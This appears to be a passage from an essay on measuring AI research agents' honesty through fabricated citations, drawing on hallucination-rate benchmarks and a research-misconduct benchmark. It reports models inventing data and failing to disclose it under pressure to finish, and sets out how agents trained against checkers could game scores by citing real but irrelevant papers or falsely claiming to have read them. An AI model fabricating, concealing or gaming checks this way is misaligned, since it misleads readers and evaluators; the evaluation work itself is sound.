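The reversal in the two-agent example also occurs among real models. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures knowledge and guessing separately in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers, rather than partial answers or responses that decline to answer. A separate net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and does not penalise declining, as Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence threshold of 0.5.

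In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 68 per cent, and a net score of 46. It must therefore have answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11 per cent and a net score of 54, which implies that it answered about 59 per cent correctly and 5 per cent wrongly. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 would get about 9 more right than Gemini 4 Carbon and 17 more wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on net score despite its lower accuracy.

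Among newer models, too, high accuracy does not guarantee a low hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy but had a hallucination rate of 59 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39 per cent of questions correctly but had hallucination rates of 64 and 81 per cent respectively.

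Developers can also lower a model's hallucination rate without raising its accuracy much. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only four percentage points. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59 per cent, but we can't conclude that the rate rose again, because Artificial Analysis removed many easy questions from the test in October.

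These results show that an evaluator can't infer an agent's candour from its accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights accuracy and hallucination rate separately even in the company's overall index, at 10 per cent and 5 per cent. The results don't show that models with high hallucination rates are dishonest, because the test gives the same mark to a model that sincerely believes a wrong answer and one that knows it is guessing. The test also doesn't ask for references.

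### Do fabricated references predict other misconduct?

A citation test would be more valuable if agents that invent references were also more likely to invent data or hide failed experiments. A limited search found only indirect evidence on whether they are, and no study that correlates the same agents' results on a citation test and a separate honesty test.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* covers 11 kinds of research misconduct, none of which concerns references. Seven models each attempted 33 tasks, for a total of 231 runs. The headline "integrity problem rate" was 34.2 per cent, but more than half of the runs it counts were only "flawed", which Yang and colleagues define as poor work without misconduct. They found explicit misconduct in 36 runs, or 15.6 per cent. The case most similar to a false citation came from Kimi 2.5 Pro, which filled gaps in a laboratory procedure with invented details, including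 a centrifuge speed, and attributed them to a "literature correlation".

Their most useful experiment for designing a citation test used the three scenarios with missing data. The models attempted each scenario three times with a prompt that forbade them to stop because of errors, missing data or uncertainty, and three times without those instructions.

| | With pressure to finish | Without pressure |
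|---|---|---|
| Runs with made-up data | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
| Runs with made-up data that the model did not disclose | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |
| Undisclosed cases as a share of runs with made-up data | 36% | 6% |

Removing the pressure hardly changed how often the models made up data, but it made them much more likely to admit it. Counting only the inventions would not have shown this difference. The prompt did not forbid disclosure, so a model could have obeyed it and still told the reader that the data were made up. A citation test should use both a neutral prompt and one that requires ten studies, because an agent that admits to making up citations under the first may not admit it under the second.

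Undisclosed cases became less common in all six models that had any, so the effect does not come from a single model. However, the 13 undisclosed cases came from only two scenarios. Ten involved the empty file of sensor readings, and Kimi produced the other three in one other scenario. The paper's abstract also overstates the result by saying that all seven models made up data, since its appendix records no such case in GPT-5.2's 18 runs. Yang and colleagues labelled the runs themselves and did not measure how well their labels agreed.

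Some evidence suggests that models prone to one kind of misconduct may be prone to others. Kimi accounted for 12 of the 36 runs with explicit misconduct, and these covered seven of the 11 categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had only one such run. If so, models that commit other kinds of misconduct might also be more likely to fabricate references.

Other results, however, are evidence against a single strong trait of research integrity. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, DeepSeek V3.2 committed misconduct in 3 runs and a large Qwen 3.5 model in 6. Tripathi and colleagues tested both models and ranked them in the opposite order, scoring DeepSeek 61 to 66 and Qwen 70 to 71. The gap of three runs could easily be chance, but two tests of such a trait should agree better than this. Tripathi and colleagues also found that models which misidentified the kind of misconduct in a request did at least as well as others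 on questions about how to handle the data (85.7 against 79.4). All their questions were multiple choice, so they measured judgement more than conduct.

A direct study would run the same agents through the citation tasks, the missing-data tasks and a test such as MASK. It would need many agents, because with seven, only a correlation above about 0.75 would be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. With 30, the threshold would be 0.36. Several models from one developer would provide less evidence than the same number from different developers, because they share training methods. The study should compare candour scores as well as fabrication rates. A well-informed agent may invent few references simply because it remembers more papers, so a low fabrication rate does not show whether it would hide a failed experiment.

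### When developers train against the checks

Once developers know how an evaluator scores references, they can improve the score without making the agent more honest. Suppose the developer of the confident agent gives it a link checker and a title search tool. Both invented studies fail these checks, so the agent replaces them with two real papers on urban heat that don't cover hospital admissions, and falsely says it has read both. Its error rate falls from 1 per cent to zero and every link works, but it makes as many false claims about its reading as before. Readers are less likely to notice them because the papers exist.

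Link checkers remove nearly all dead links when a capable model uses them, but *BizSage* found that about 40 per cent of one agent's valid references came from unrelated fields. Nobody has shown that training against existence checks causes agents to substitute irrelevant papers, but a score based only on whether cited works exist would not penalise it.

| What the score rewards | How an agent can raise it without being more candid | What would reveal this |
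|---|---|---|
| Working links | Replace a dead address with any live page | Reading a sample of pages to see whether they support the claims |
| Works that exist | Replace invented studies with real but irrelevant ones | The same reading, done by someone who knows the subject |
| Few fabrications per report | Cite less or decline difficult tasks | Tasks for which good sources exist |
| Warnings on fabrications | Put a warning on every reference | The share of genuine references that carry a warning |
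| Opening every cited page | Request each page and ignore its contents | Comparing the report's claims with the text of the page |

Developers can limit the damage by leaving some of these checks out of training and using them only for evaluation. Evaluators can also keep some tasks private and compare the scores with those on published tasks. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models on AA-Omniscience and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that developers had trained on the published questions. This comparison would not catch every trick, though, because an agent that has learned to put a warning on every reference will do so on private tasks too.

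### The case for using the measure anyway

Citation checks have practical advantages over most other tests of honesty. Yang and colleagues had a language model judge whether runs contained misconduct, but its accuracy stayed below 85 per cent even with a checklist for each scenario and the full record of the run. Checking whether a cited source exists, or checking the run's log, avoids most of that judgement. Agents also cite sources in their ordinary work, so the evaluator doesn't have to assign the agent a role or ask it about its beliefs.

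The measure is worth having even if it predicts nothing else. Readers benefit when a report has fewer invented studies, whatever the reason, and when they know which references the agent did not verify. A developer who trains an agent to pass these checks, including the ones on candour, will have a more useful research tool, though not necessarily one that is honest about other things.

Training an agent against the checks makes a good score weaker evidence of honesty, because the agent may have learned only to satisfy the checker. It also makes a bad score stronger evidence of a problem. If an agent has a working search tool and a prompt that allows it to report finding nothing, but still claims to have read a study that does not exist, neither inability to search nor pressure to finish is a good explanation. The evaluator should then examine other claims from the same runs, starting with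 those that can be checked against the log, such as claims to have run particular analyses.
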